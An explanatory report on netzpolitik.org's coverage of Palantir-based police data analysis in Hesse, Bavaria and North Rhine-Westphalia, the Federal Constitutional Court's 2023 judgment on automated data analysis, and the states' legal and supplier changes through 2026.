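# netzpolitik.org on Palantir and automated police data analysis in Germany

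## What do the police systems do, and how has netzpolitik.org covered them?

netzpolitik.org is a German news site on digital rights. For several years it has reported on software with which police forces join their separate databases and search them for links between people, places, objects and events. The German term for this is *automatisierte Datenanalyse*, automated data analysis, and some people call it data mining. Three of Germany's 16 states, Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Bavaria, built their systems on Gotham, a product of the US company Palantir. The billionaire Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir in 2003, and its customers include the US military, intelligence services and the immigration agency ICE, as netzpolitik.org recalled in *Palantir is really toxic*, a 2026 interview with two American campaigners against the company. In February 2023 Germany's highest court for basic rights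 set limits on such analysis in a judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), and several states have changed their police laws since.

Readers fund most of the site through donations. Its founder, Markus Beckedahl, told the Luxembourg magazine forum (2016) that donations made up four fifths of the budget, and advertising and job notices the rest. Those figures are ten years old, but the site still relies on donations and publishes reports on its income and spending. It is also open about its position. One of the appeals it collects under *Warum netzpolitik.org* ("Why netzpolitik.org") has the slogan "We fight for your digital rights!"

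Constanze Kurz, a computer scientist and one of the site's main authors on this subject, is also a participant in the dispute. She is an honorary spokesperson of the Chaos Computer Club (CCC), according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk's short profile, *Dr. Constanze Kurz*. The CCC is a hacker association that gives technical opinions to courts and parliaments. Kurz spoke for it at the Federal Constitutional Court's oral hearing in December 2022, and in March 2026 she co-wrote its opinion to the court on Hesse's revised police act (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*). The CCC has also joined the Society for Civil Rights (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, GFF), the organisation behind the main court cases, in a constitutional complaint against Bavaria. Such a complaint lets people affected by a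 law ask the court to examine whether it breaches their basic rights. Kurz has real expertise, which the court has asked for, but because she is involved in the dispute, it is sensible to check the basic facts about the software against ministries and judgments wherever possible.

Policing in Germany is mainly a matter for the states. Each has its own police act, databases and interior minister, so the same American product runs under three different names. Officers act under their state's police act when they are preventing a danger or a crime, and under the federal Code of Criminal Procedure when they are investigating a crime that has already happened. Bavaria's interior ministry invoked both laws in May 2022 in its answer to *Offene Fragen nach dem Zuschlag für neues Recherche- und Analysesystem* (Adjei and Schulze, 2022), a written question from two Green members of the state parliament.

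The databases are split the same way. In Hesse, for example, the information system POLAS holds law-enforcement data, while CRIME-ST is for preventive work. Software that joins the two makes data from one kind of work searchable for the other. Under the German constitutional principle of purpose limitation, police may use data for a purpose other than the original one only if a law justifies the change.

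### How the software joins police records

Older police IT consisted of many separate programs, each with its own users, types of data and permitted purposes. Hesse's government justified its new system by arguing that this separation caused police to miss signs of imminent crimes. It cited the NSU, a neo-Nazi group that committed a series of murders across Germany while police authorities failed to share information.

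The software first copies data from police databases. In Hesse, data from three databases pass automatically to the analysis platform, which synchronises with them regularly so that deletions in the source carry over. The software then turns the entries into objects, such as a person, a phone number, a car or an address, and links each object to the records in which it appears. If a witness statement in one file and a vehicle registration in another have the same name and date of birth, a rule may treat the two entries as one person, so that the statement and the car are linked to the same person. In Bavaria, according to the ministry, police analysts set these rules, the software does not influence them, and the system logs every merger.

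An officer then runs a search. A 2018 Worldcrunch report describes a chief inspector in Hesse opening the program to a search box, which the reporter compared to a "Robocop version of Google". The results include a person's or object's connections, which the program can draw as a network. The officer judges what the results mean. The Bavarian ministry stressed in 2022 that its system draws no conclusions and calculates no probabilities.

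Kurz and colleagues object that this description starts too late. By the time the officer types a name, the software has already combined the old databases into a new one and produced new data by linking and weighting entries. They say this happens without any specific occasion and again with every change to the system, so an analysis affects everyone in the joined database, including people nobody ever searches for. The ministry denied that the software analyses data automatically, but in the same reply described an automated merger of data by fixed rules. Both sides therefore agree that the data is merged automatically, but disagree about whether the merger already counts as analysis.

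At the hearing in December 2022, a Hesse official gave the judges a real case, which the broadcaster DW reported in DW's *Germany* (2022). Police had arrested a suspect after the robbery of a cash machine. They used the state's system to analyse the navigation device from his vehicle and found that it had been near other cash machines that robbers had attacked. The legal news outlet Legal Tribune Online found this "very close to traditional police work". In a later DW report, the arrest came after the software had shown that a certain car was near several crime scenes. In that version the link led police to the suspect, rather than telling them more about a man they already suspected. The case is also a slightly odd example to use in support of a power in the police act, which serves prevention, because it shows officers solving past robberies. It shows prevention only if one assumes that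 the robberies would have continued.

A state may not have switched on everything Gotham can do. Kurz and colleagues note that Palantir advertises Gotham as "AI-powered" and as a way to combine data from the public and private sectors. Peter Beuth, then Hesse's interior minister, told the judges in 2022 that his state's version did not automatically sift social media or the internet and used no artificial intelligence. Bavaria said that year that its version would not use machine learning, create automatic profiles or connect automatically to outside sources. The Bavarian ministry also rejected the term data mining, relying on an older federal government definition of it as methods that search large stocks of data independently, mostly with statistics, to generate new knowledge.

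These assurances describe the software as the two states ran it in 2022. Hesse lifted legal restrictions on AI in its system in December 2024. Kurz and colleagues argue that the real reach of such a platform depends more on configuration, training and updates than on the wording of the law. Outsiders can check little of this. Simon Egbert, a sociologist at Bielefeld University who studies police software, told DW in 2022 that the critical public had trouble "even forming an opinion about what is actually happening".

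### Hessendata, DAR and VeRA

Hesse was the first German state to buy Gotham, in 2017, and named its version Hessendata. Blätter, a monthly political journal, dates the tests to 2017 and regular use to 2018. This timeline fits the legal history, since the state parliament created a separate legal basis for the system in June 2018, making Hesse the first German state to write such a power into its police act.

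The interior minister told the Federal Constitutional Court which data the platform used at the time of the proceedings. It automatically received data from the databases POLAS, CRIME-ST and ComVor (the case management system for all proceedings). It also used telecommunications traffic data, including data from radio cell queries, which cover phones that were in range of a given mast. Other data came from devices such as seized mobile phones and from police telexes, a kind of internal e-mail. Officers could request data from other states, the federation or foreign countries for a particular case, and could request social network data with a court order. The platform had no direct connection to the internet, and the domestic intelligence services supplied no data.

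Hessendata was accessible from any police workstation in Hesse, but only officers with special training, most of them criminal investigators, could work with the data. Their rights varied by user group. At the hearing, the ministry said 2,099 people had access and put the number of cases at around 14,000 a year. An official told the court that investigators had also used Hessendata against the far-right "Reichsbürger" network, some of whose members are charged with plotting to overthrow the government.

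The purchase was controversial in Hesse from early on. A state parliamentary committee of inquiry examined whether the government had bought the software lawfully. Its interim report, the Hessischer Landtag's *Zwischenbericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/3* (2019), appeared with dissenting reports by the Social Democrats, Die Linke and the Free Democrats, all in opposition at the time.

North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, calls its system DAR, short for cross-database analysis and research. Blätter says DAR has supported police investigations since May 2022, but Adjei and Schulze already described it as in operation in their question of 24 March 2022, and the Bavarian ministry did not correct them. Most likely, officers were working with it in some form before regular use began. A question printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament, expands DAR differently,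 as "data analysis and research".

That question describes Hessendata, DAR and the Bavarian system alike as tools for evaluating data from sources that include social networks and other open sources, and it cites a netzpolitik.org article from 2025. The official statements support a narrower claim for Hesse and Bavaria. Officers there can add such material to the system in individual cases, and neither state described an automatic feed.

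Bavaria's system is VeRA, the cross-procedural research and analysis platform. According to official answers, it can automatically query four police sources: the system for recording and processing incidents, the system for larger investigations, the state's search database and police correspondence about current situations. Selected data from the emergency control system and the program for traffic offences are available if a case requires them, so a driver whose only contact with the police was a speeding fine may appear in the data. In individual cases, officers can import radio cell data, investigation reports and extracts from seized devices by hand. They can also send single queries from VeRA to outside registers, including the residents' register, the Central Register of Foreigners, the national weapons register and the office that handles airline passenger data. The Bavarian state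 government has since stated that VeRA draws exclusively on the internal systems of the Bavarian police. Judging by the ministry's list from 2022, this is accurate for the automatic connections but overstated for the manual imports and single queries.

According to the government, only specialists in the regional police forces and the state criminal police office use VeRA. The criminal police office runs the platform in its own data centre. Palantir's employees initially handle maintenance, working on police premises with an escort, and the ministry has ruled out remote access.

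Sources also give different dates for VeRA, depending on which stage they count. Blätter reports that testing began in 2022 and regular use at the end of 2024. The IT news site heise online's *Federal Council calls for rapid deployment for the police* reports that a formal pilot ran from 2 September to 24 December 2024. The GFF maintains that the police used the software for at least a year without a legal basis.

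The order is worth about 5 million euros a year to Palantir over five years, or roughly 25 million in total. This covers licences, service, hardware and introducing the system. The state pays separately for its own staff, outside lawyers and security measures, and the ministry gave only rough estimates of the whole project's cost. The contract runs until April 2027, and Bavaria can extend it by a year up to four times, which would take it to 2031.

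In March 2022, Bavaria agreed a framework contract with Palantir from which every German state may order without holding its own tender. According to a document of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the parliament of the neighbouring state, the government there decided in September 2024 to introduce its own VeRA. On 18 October, the interior ministry instructed the police's technical headquarters to use the Bavarian contract as the basis. Palantir is therefore the quickest option for a minister who wants such software.

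### The reporting since 2022

netzpolitik.org covered the Bavarian award when it happened. The article, which the site files under *harald pickert*, the name of the state criminal police chief at the time, reported heavy criticism on data protection grounds and quoted the phrase "questionable award procedure". The official record gives the critics something to work with, though less than the phrase suggests. In its announcement of 7 March 2022, the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Herrmann* (2022), the government declared that Palantir alone met the strict criteria of a Europe-wide tender. Two months later the interior ministry told Adjei and Schulze that two other bidders had also met three central criteria. These concerned turnover, staff and a reference customer, which had to be a German security authority with at least 100 users of the product. Both statements can be true if the other two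 failed elsewhere, but the ministry named no point on which they did. In a separate answer, which the Bayerischer Landtag published, it insisted that nobody had changed the mandatory criteria during the procedure.

From 2024 the subject moved to federal politics and to states that had no such system yet, where the site's methods are easier to see. It publishes draft laws that ministries have not released. The older entries on its topic page *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* include the full draft of a new act for the Federal Criminal Police Office under interior minister Nancy Faeser, and later a security package by her successor, Alexander Dobrindt, with powers for face search and Palantir-style analysis. Publishing at this stage lets civil society groups and opposition politicians react before a cabinet has settled on a text. The site also questions governments directly. For one article it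 asked the state interior ministries whether a German or European alternative to Palantir was in sight, and reported in the headline that there was none.

Much of the remaining coverage is parliamentary reporting on state police acts, which few national media do. The site followed the hearing on Berlin's new police act, the Saxon Social Democrats' resistance to their coalition partner's plans, and the passage of a bill in Saxony-Anhalt despite severe criticism from the experts parliament had invited. When Dobrindt declined to rule out Palantir soon after taking office, the site quoted the Green politician Konstantin von Notz, who called Dobrindt highly implausible, in an article on its page for *Palantir Technologies GmbH*.

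In most of this coverage, netzpolitik.org argues that the main problem is the merging and secret screening of large amounts of police data, whoever supplies the software. A 2025 article on the complaint against Bavaria, whose title translates as "The problem is not only called Palantir", sets out this argument. Kurz repeated it to DW and added that the police would depend on Palantir's deliberately opaque product for years. The objection to the analysis itself separates the site from many of Palantir's other opponents. When the Greens in North Rhine-Westphalia voted unanimously against the company in 2026, netzpolitik.org reported the vote with impatience because the party hardly questioned automated data analysis itself.

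The newer entries under *Automatisierte Datenanalyse* run through 2026 and also cover software that assesses how people behave in front of cameras. They include news, interviews and pieces marked as comment. An interview with Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, is a good example of the site's better work. Kamp criticises the city's plans for such cameras, but she is also sceptical about mandatory checks by her own office. The site included her scepticism in its summary, although it is awkward for anyone who hopes that oversight will solve the problem.

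The site's headlines are less precise than its article summaries. In a headline about North Rhine-Westphalia, it wrote that the "Palantir law" did not conform to the constitution, but in the summary it reported only that the state's data protection commissioner doubts the provision is lawful, not that a court had ruled against it. It also wrote of a "Palantir police law" in Saxony-Anhalt while reporting that nobody had yet decided whether the state would use Palantir's software, although opposition members expected Palantir to get the order after an earlier answer from the state government. The label is handy, but it weakens the site's own argument because readers who know these acts only as Palantir laws may well conclude that a different supplier would solve the problem.

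## What did the Federal Constitutional Court decide in February 2023?

On 16 February 2023 the First Senate of the Federal Constitutional Court, one of its two panels of judges, ruled on constitutional complaints against the police acts of Hesse and Hamburg. It found that both states let their police use automated data analysis without a strong enough reason, and it explained in detail what a better law would need. It did not forbid such analysis, and the choice of supplier did not affect the result.

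### The complaints and the outcome

Five people challenged the Hesse act and six challenged the Hamburg act. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF) brought the Hesse case in 2019 with the Humanist Union, a civil rights association, and two smaller groups of data protection activists and computer scientists. According to the Humanist Union's announcement *Mündliche Verhandlung in Karlsruhe*, two of the complainants, Tronje Döhmer and Franz-Josef Hanke, called the hearing a first success. In Hamburg, the GFF worked with partners including the journalists' union DJU, according to the Humanist Union's *Big Data bei Polizei und Verfassungsschutz (Tacheles)*.

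The Hesse complaint originally also challenged police spyware and new powers for the state's domestic intelligence service. Three months before the hearing, the complainants' lawyer, the Frankfurt law professor Tobias Singelnstein (2022), withdrew several of these points in a letter to the court. The judgment deals only with data analysis.

The two clauses, § 25a of the Hesse act and § 49 of the Hamburg act, had almost the same wording. Each gave police one power to analyse data to avert a danger to certain legal interests, and another to do so in "justified individual cases" to prevent serious crimes, defined as those for which the Code of Criminal Procedure lists telephone tapping as an option. The court examined only the power to prevent crimes, and only whether the law required a good enough reason for using it. It dismissed the other objections as inadmissible because the complainants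 had not shown clearly enough how their rights might be at risk. The power to avert dangers therefore stayed as it was. Police in Hesse used that power in about 2,000 cases a year and the power to prevent crimes in about 12,000, so the ruling affected most of their use of Hessendata.

Hamburg's power to prevent crimes was void immediately. The city's police had never used it, and the judges saw no sign that they planned to. The court treated Hesse more gently. It declared the same power incompatible with the constitution but left it in force until the state passed a new law, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest. The judges explained that the power mattered to Hesse's police, who had not yet used its more far-reaching possibilities. In the meantime, the police could use it only under these conditions:

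- Specific facts had to support a suspicion that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime. The relevant list was now a narrower one, which otherwise applies to secret remote searches of computers.
- The circumstances of that case had to suggest that similar crimes would follow and would endanger people's life or limb, or the existence or security of the Federation or a state.
- Officers had to confirm in writing, in each case, that these conditions were met and that the data they used was suitable for preventing the expected crime.
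- They could not use information from bugged homes, remote searches, telephone surveillance, telecommunications traffic data, long-term observation, undercover investigators, informants or similarly serious measures.

The court based these conditions on what Hesse's police said they already did, which was to start from a past crime and predict whether more would follow. It added that the conditions did not predetermine the new law.

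### Why the analysis of stored data needs its own justification

The court first found that an analysis interferes with the right to informational self-determination of everyone whose personal data goes into it. Joining and reusing data from separate databases is already an interference, and the new knowledge the analysis produces can be a further one. This partly supports the objection by Kurz and colleagues that the effect on people begins before an officer types a name. However, the judges considered the interference lighter because matching takes seconds and has no consequences for people whose data produces no match.

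An interference can be lawful if it is sufficiently justified. The court accepted the states' basic argument that police face growing and very mixed streams of data, especially in terrorism and organised crime. It also accepted that no milder method would be equally good at finding signs of serious crimes in this data. The remaining question was proportionality, that is, whether the benefit justifies the burden on the people affected.

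The court's decision relies partly on purpose limitation. The same authority may reuse data for the same task and to protect the same legal interests, even if the data is only a lead for further inquiries. To reuse data for a new purpose, police must meet a test the court calls the hypothetical recollection of data: the constitution would have to allow them to collect the data again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. For example, if police tapped a phone to solve a murder, they might use the recording to prevent another killing, but not to find a bicycle thief. The data must also give police a specific basis for further investigation. The rules are stricter for data from bugged homes and remote searches, which police may reuse only if there is an acute or at least an identifiable danger.

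Software can follow these rules only if it can tell where each piece of data came from. At the hearing in December 2022, everyone who addressed the point agreed that the police did not label the data in practice. The Society for Civil Rights concluded that the states had not adequately explained how they could respect purpose limitation without labels. The court shared the concern but could not rule on it, because the complainants had not raised the issue properly in their filings.

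Purpose limitation alone may also be too weak. The judges noted that the principle dates from a time when people did most of the reading and linking, so the police could learn only as much as people could work through. The software is designed to remove that limit. It can combine scattered entries into a picture of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no officer could have produced by hand, sometimes close to a full profile. The analysis therefore intrudes on people's rights beyond the original data collection and needs its own justification.

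### The sliding scale

The severity of the interference depends mainly on the data and the method. It increases with the amount of data, long storage periods, and a direct connection to the internet. It also increases if the police use biometric data, data about people who aren't under suspicion, or data from other authorities or the intelligence services. It decreases if officers must add files by hand for each case or if only a few officers have access.

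The least intrusive method is a simple comparison, in which an officer enters a person's details and the program lists the matching records. The method is more intrusive if the program carries out many steps automatically, looks for statistical anomalies without a search term, or rates people instead of only finding them. Searching for dangerous places is usually less intrusive than searching for dangerous people.

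The weight then determines how good a reason the police need for the analysis and what they may use it to protect. The Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), summarizes this scale.

| Weight of the interference | Reason the police need | What they may protect |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Identifiable danger | Only particularly weighty interests, such as life, limb, liberty or the security of the state |
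| Less serious, option 1 | Identifiable danger | Interests of at least considerable weight, including the prevention of considerable crimes |
| Less serious, option 2 | Less than an identifiable danger | Only particularly weighty interests |
| No deeper insight than police could realistically gain by hand, or a search for places only | A reason that satisfies purpose limitation | Whatever purpose limitation allows for the data in question |

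An identifiable danger is a fairly demanding condition. The police need facts that show at least what type of incident may happen and that it will happen within a foreseeable time. The facts must also point to particular people, whom the police know well enough to aim the measure mainly at them. General experience, such as the knowledge that burglars often strike again, is not enough. The police do not have to know exactly how the harm would come about.

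### Two invented statutes

Suppose a state lets trained officers check a name or number plate against two databases held by its own police. The statute excludes data about witnesses and victims, phone data, and anything from covert surveillance. It allows the program only to make one comparison and list the matches, and it bans self-learning software. An officer trying to stop a series of break-ins enters a number plate that a neighbour wrote down, and learns that patrols recorded the same car near two earlier break-ins. Another officer could have found the same link by searching the files by hand for a week.

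This narrow statute could probably rest on purpose limitation alone, so the police would not need an identifiable danger. They would still need a reason for each search, because the court ruled out analysing personal data for crime prevention without any grounds. The state would also have to provide for oversight. If parliament later allowed the program to automatically trace the car to its owner and the owner to his contacts, the results would soon go beyond what an officer could find by hand. Parliament could then either require an identifiable danger and let the police use the program against considerable crimes, or accept a weaker reason and restrict the program to protecting life and similarly weighty interests.

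Suppose another state lets its police analyse everything they hold or can obtain, including accident reports, phone data and posts from social networks. The software looks for unusual patterns without needing a search term, learns from the results and rates how dangerous people are. Under such a broad statute, the police could use the software only if there were an identifiable danger to life, limb or another particularly weighty interest. They could run it if a known man had told friends that he would attack a railway station within weeks, but not merely because it was December and terrorists had attacked Christmas markets before.

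Even with that condition, the broad statute might fail. Self-learning systems need special procedural safeguards, and the court expressly left open whether parliament must also limit the data and methods when it sets the highest threshold. The condition also stops the police from using the search to find completely unknown suspects, since they must already know roughly what will happen and who is involved. Yet the judges recognised that an open search is more likely to turn up signs of a danger nobody has noticed. A parliament that wants the police to search earlier has to choose something closer to the narrow statute.

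### Why the Hesse and Hamburg clauses failed

As worded, both clauses were close to the broad statute, with almost no limits on the data and none on the methods. Hesse pointed out that its police did much less than the clause allowed. The court replied that what counts is what a law permits, even if the police have no plans to use all of it or the technology does not exist yet. It therefore did not have to settle whether Hessendata amounted to "predictive policing", a question on which experts disagreed, as DW reported after the hearing. It was enough that the wording of the clause would have allowed software to rate how dangerous a person is.

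Hamburg's parliament had tried to prevent this by replacing "data analysis" with "data interpretation" to make clear that no self-learning program would judge people. The court saw no real difference between the terms.

Both clauses were limited to "justified individual cases", but the court also found this limit insufficient. Hesse's ministry said that its officers examined the circumstances of a past crime before predicting new ones. At the hearing, however, the court learned that for some types of crime the police always assumed more would follow. They also routinely treated all data on the platform as suitable. Since Hesse had not published its practice, the judges could not examine it further. They added that the list of crimes included acts of preparation, which can be punishable before anyone is in danger.

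### Bystanders, errors and self-learning software

Much of the data concerned people who had done nothing wrong. Hesse's case management system held data on witnesses, people who had reported a crime and people involved in traffic accidents. When the judges asked about them, the ministry answered that nobody was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because a person became involved as soon as the police recorded anything about them. That answer probably didn't help the state's case. The court held that the clauses exposed such people to further investigation without any grounds for suspicion.

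Phone data raises the same issue on a larger scale. The federal data protection commissioner told the court that a single radio cell query produces around 100,000 pieces of data, and the Hesse commissioner said that two years of such queries were accessible. The ministry replied that its officers used this data only to avert dangers, not under the power to prevent crimes. The court said such a limit has to be in the law or in published rules.

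The court was also concerned that the software might lead police to treat innocent people as suspects. The more prone a system is to errors, the heavier the interference, and complex programs need safeguards for finding and correcting mistakes. The state may have to monitor how the software performs over time. The judges recognized that automation can prevent discrimination but can also make it worse. They were strictest about disadvantages linked to constitutionally protected traits, such as origin or religion. Software that searches large amounts of data for statistical links therefore needs data of sufficient quality and protection against distorted selection.

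Self-learning systems make all of this harder to check, because they can change the profiles they search for or create new ones. The court allowed the police to use them only with special safeguards. It also mentioned that if software comes from private companies or foreign states, third parties might manipulate or access data without anyone noticing. This part of the reasoning is closest to the later debate about Palantir, although it applies to other private suppliers too.

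### What parliament must decide itself

If a state wants its police to analyse data before there is an identifiable danger, its parliament must write the main limits into the law. A police promise to keep the software's settings cautious is not enough. The law must specify which databases the platform may use, or at least the criteria for choosing them, and how far data may flow in automatically. It must exclude self-learning systems and limit how much the program does by itself. Unless the data is very limited from the start, the law must give access only to qualified officers.

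The police may not use data from bugged homes or remote searches in this kind of preventive analysis. They may use data from other serious measures only under strict conditions, and they must label it or keep it separate before the analysis starts. If they cannot do this in practice, they may not use such analysis to prevent crimes.

Parliament can leave technical details to the administration, which must then document and publish its rules. The court required this because people rarely find out that the police have analysed their data, so they rarely sue, and the courts get few chances to clarify vague rules. Data protection officers need the published rules and a written explanation for each case to check what the police have done. If there are too many cases, they can check random samples.

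Because of gaps in the complaints, the court left several questions undecided, including whether the interests Hesse and Hamburg had chosen to protect were important enough, whether their oversight was adequate, and exactly which safeguards complex software needs.

### How others read the ruling

The court ruled on legislation in Hesse and Hamburg, as the title of its press release indicates. Palantir appears in the judgment as the company from which Hesse bought Gotham, and the court's limits would also apply to a program that the police had written themselves. Some of the first reports made the ruling sound like a ban, including the professional association IAPP's *German Constitutional Court blocks police use of surveillance software* (2023). *Police use of surveillance software ruled unconstitutional* (2023), from International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that promotes democracy,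 went further. It reported that the court had found the use of Palantir's software in both states unconstitutional, and that the system relied on data from intelligence agencies. But Hamburg had never applied its clause, and Hesse had told the court that it used no data from the domestic intelligence services.

Reuters' *German police use of software to fight crime unlawful, court says* (2023) described the ruling as a win for Palantir's critics, which is a fair description of the result. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF) also calls it a landmark victory, but notes that police may in principle use such software, provided that the law sets the conditions. The headline of a later interview with GFF lawyer Franziska Görlitz, "The more invasive the technology, the higher the hurdles", sums up well how strict those conditions must be (heise online's *Police data analysis*).

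The detectives' union, the Bund Deutscher Kriminalbeamter (BDK), acknowledged the defeat in its first statement, *Automatisierte Datenauswertung* (2023), published the day after the judgment. In a later editorial, the BDK stressed that the court had confirmed that police may use automated analysis to prevent serious crimes. This account is correct and does not contradict the GFF, but it is slightly more favorable to the police, because the permission depends on how narrowly parliament writes the law.

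netzpolitik.org uses the ruling mainly as a standard for new police laws. In articles listed under *Automatisierte Datenanalyse*, it reported that the experts' criticism of Saxony-Anhalt's bill concerned the court's requirements, and it predicted that the new rules would probably not survive a review in Karlsruhe. This coverage treats the judgment as a set of conditions that a law can meet or miss, which is how the court meant it. The site's opinion pieces go further. A comment on the recent wave of security laws, with a caption that lists a "mega-database" alongside video AI and face search, argues that automated surveillance tools have no place in a democracy. As a political position this is open to anyone, but the judgment does not support it, since the court accepted automated analysis in principle.

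Germany's data protection authorities concentrated on the court's practical instructions. In May 2023, the DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023) repeated the court's criteria for how serious the interference is and called on police and intelligence services to observe them. Parliaments have been slower to take up those instructions. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, Bergemann and Kinz (2026) point out that the court showed lawmakers in detail how to make the interference less serious, above all through the choice of databases, and find it hard to understand why lawmakers have made so little use of this.

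## What did the states do after the ruling?

None of the three states that worked with Gotham gave up automated data analysis after February 2023. Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia rewrote their clauses on it, Bavaria added one, and Baden-Württemberg also became a Palantir customer. The Society for Civil Rights (GFF) went back to the Federal Constitutional Court, which has not yet ruled on the subject again. The most visible change came in November 2026, when North Rhine-Westphalia chose a German supplier.

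| State | Law | Court case | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse | Clause amended in 2023 | Second GFF complaint, June 2024, pending | Palantir |
| Bavaria | New clause in 2024 | GFF complaint, July 2025, pending | Palantir, contract to April 2027 with options to extend |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Clause amended in November 2025 | GFF complaint of 2022, which the court declined to hear in February 2026 | Palantir until October 2027, then Celonis |
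| Baden-Württemberg | New clause in November 2025 | None among the GFF's cases | Palantir, contract to 2030 |

### Hesse

Hesse's parliament amended the police act before the court's deadline, but according to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, it left essential rules to the police instead of setting clear limits itself. The judgment lets parliaments delegate only technical details, so the new dispute is largely about which rules count as technical details.

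The GFF lodged its second complaint in June 2024 (1 BvR 1557/24). The court has since served the complaint on the other parties, and the Chaos Computer Club submitted an opinion dated 27 March 2026 as part of this stage. The court turns down most constitutional complaints without serving them, so it probably intends to examine this one properly. Half a year after the GFF filed, Hesse changed its law to lift the restrictions on AI.

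Hesse's relationship with Palantir seems to have been close. *Palantirs Geschäfte in Europa* (Biselli and Kurz, 2026), netzpolitik.org's part of a research project with media from across Europe and Israel, mentions desks for Palantir employees at the Hesse police. Its source is a documentary film, not an official document. The claim is plausible, since Palantir staff also work on police premises in Bavaria.

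Even so, Hesse may give up Palantir's software. *Umstrittene Polizei-Software* (Rath, 2026), in the newspaper taz, reports that in September 2026 the state's interior minister, the Christian Democrat Roman Poseck, said he was ready to do so, provided that the rival program first improves. The headline's phrase "entry into the exit" is about right, but it doesn't give a date, and Poseck can keep Palantir's software for as long as he considers the rival program inadequate.

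### Bavaria

The Bavarian police tested VeRA with real personal data, which the GFF criticises because the state had no specific legal basis for such analysis at the time. The state parliament created one in 2024 by adding Article 61a to the Police Tasks Act.

The interior ministry had seen no gap in the law because it relied on the existing police act and the Code of Criminal Procedure. That position was already doubtful after the judgment of February 2023, and the decision to write a special clause made it even harder to defend. But that decision does not settle the matter, because a parliament may also pass a clause to remove doubts about a power the police already had.

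In July 2025 the GFF, supported by the Chaos Computer Club, lodged a constitutional complaint against Article 61a. The case is pending. The complaint concerns the data of people who have given the police no reason to investigate them. No one disputes that the system includes these people. A report by the news agency dpa in the Bayerische Staatszeitung, a weekly newspaper on Bavarian politics, describes a search across tens of millions of pieces of information, including details about witnesses. The open question is whether the clause limits the use of such data strictly enough.

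Bavaria is keeping Palantir for now. In September 2026 the ministry said that a one-year extension of the contract, which ends in April 2027, currently seemed necessary "until a corresponding German or European solution is available". It repeated this in November, after North Rhine-Westphalia had chosen a company from Munich, the Bavarian capital. The ministry said it wanted to become more independent in the long run but needed VeRA's capabilities until then.

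The dates partly explain this. North Rhine-Westphalia does not have to replace Palantir until October 2027, half a year after the Bavarian contract ends. A one-year extension would take Bavaria to April 2028, by which time its police could see how the new program performs elsewhere. The lack of an alternative would then be a weaker reason for the ministry to extend the contract again.

### North Rhine-Westphalia

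The GFF had filed a complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia's law in October 2022, before the judgment on Hesse and Hamburg (GFF, 2022). It challenged section 23(6) of the state's police act, the clause on which the police based DAR, and pointed to the close connection with the two cases already before the court. As a fallback, it argued that the clause also failed to meet the constitutional standards for dragnet searches, an older method in which police compare whole sets of records to find people who fit a profile.

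*Patchwork Policing* (2025), a short text on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, reports that North Rhine-Westphalia and Baden-Württemberg both amended their police acts in November 2025 to enable or expand the use of Palantir's software. In February 2026 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint.

The GFF names no reason for the refusal, and the court does not have to give one when it declines a complaint. Judging by the order of events, the court may have refused because the state had extensively rewritten the rules by February 2026, so a judgment on the version the GFF attacked in 2022 would have had little practical use. If so, the refusal was not a ruling on whether either version is constitutional, and the state did not win on the substance. The 2023 judgment did not decide whether the new clause is constitutional either.

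The refusal matters in practice because a complaint aimed directly at a statute must normally reach the court within a year of the statute's entry into force. In mid-2026 the GFF listed only its Hesse and Bavaria cases as pending, and neither of the two laws from November 2025 was among them. People can still sue after the deadline, but only if they find out that the police have analysed their data.

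The sharpest official criticism of the new clause comes from the state's data protection commissioner, who doubts in her activity report that it is lawful, according to netzpolitik.org. Her opinion deserves weight because her office supervises how the police handle data and has no stake in who supplies the software, but only a court can strike down the clause.

The same article reported that the interior minister, Herbert Reul, was considering alternatives to Palantir. On 24 November 2026 his ministry announced that Celonis, a software company based in Munich with a second site in Aachen, had won a Europe-wide tender. netzpolitik.org's earlier finding that no German or European alternative was in sight is now out of date for at least one state.

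The program is called Lens, short for "Law Enforcement and Security Services". *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* (Monroy, 2026) reports that Palantir's contract runs out in October 2027 and that the new one can last up to seven years, so Celonis could supply the police until about 2034. It adds that the software is to run only in an IT environment that the police operate themselves.

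The state will have paid Palantir 39 million euros over the whole contract. If the contract period starts with the trial phase in 2020, that is between five and six million euros a year, close to what Bavaria pays. The ministry says Celonis is cheaper, but its statement, as quoted in the Bayerische Staatszeitung, contains no price, so the saving is hard to check.

Reul made clear that the change of supplier does not mean less analysis, saying he had always insisted that investigators would keep this technology because they needed it to prevent serious crimes. He described the Palantir platform as a "digital puzzle" of the weapons register, residents' registration data and internal police systems. Officers use it in cases of terrorism, sexual violence against children, organised crime, threatened mass shootings and homicide. According to the ministry, they also analyse outside sources such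 as social media channels. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Lens will have access to less data than DAR.

Almost every party liked something about the award. The Green economics minister, Mona Neubaur, welcomed it as a contribution to digital sovereignty, the state's ability to run its IT without depending on a foreign supplier. The Free Democrats said their pressure had worked, and the Social Democrats, who had criticised the software since the trial phase, called the exit long overdue. Civil rights groups were less pleased because the police will keep linking and searching the same kinds of data.

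*Polizeisoftware in NRW*, by Schmalenberg, reports that Palantir criticised the decision and warned of security risks. A second article by Schmalenberg reports that the parliamentary groups in Düsseldorf rejected the company's criticism. Palantir has a commercial interest because Bavaria, Hesse and Baden-Württemberg are all looking at alternatives, but that alone does not make its warning wrong. Lens will hold some of the most sensitive data in the state, and the police have until October 2027 to switch systems. An independent security test before then would be more useful than assurances from either side.

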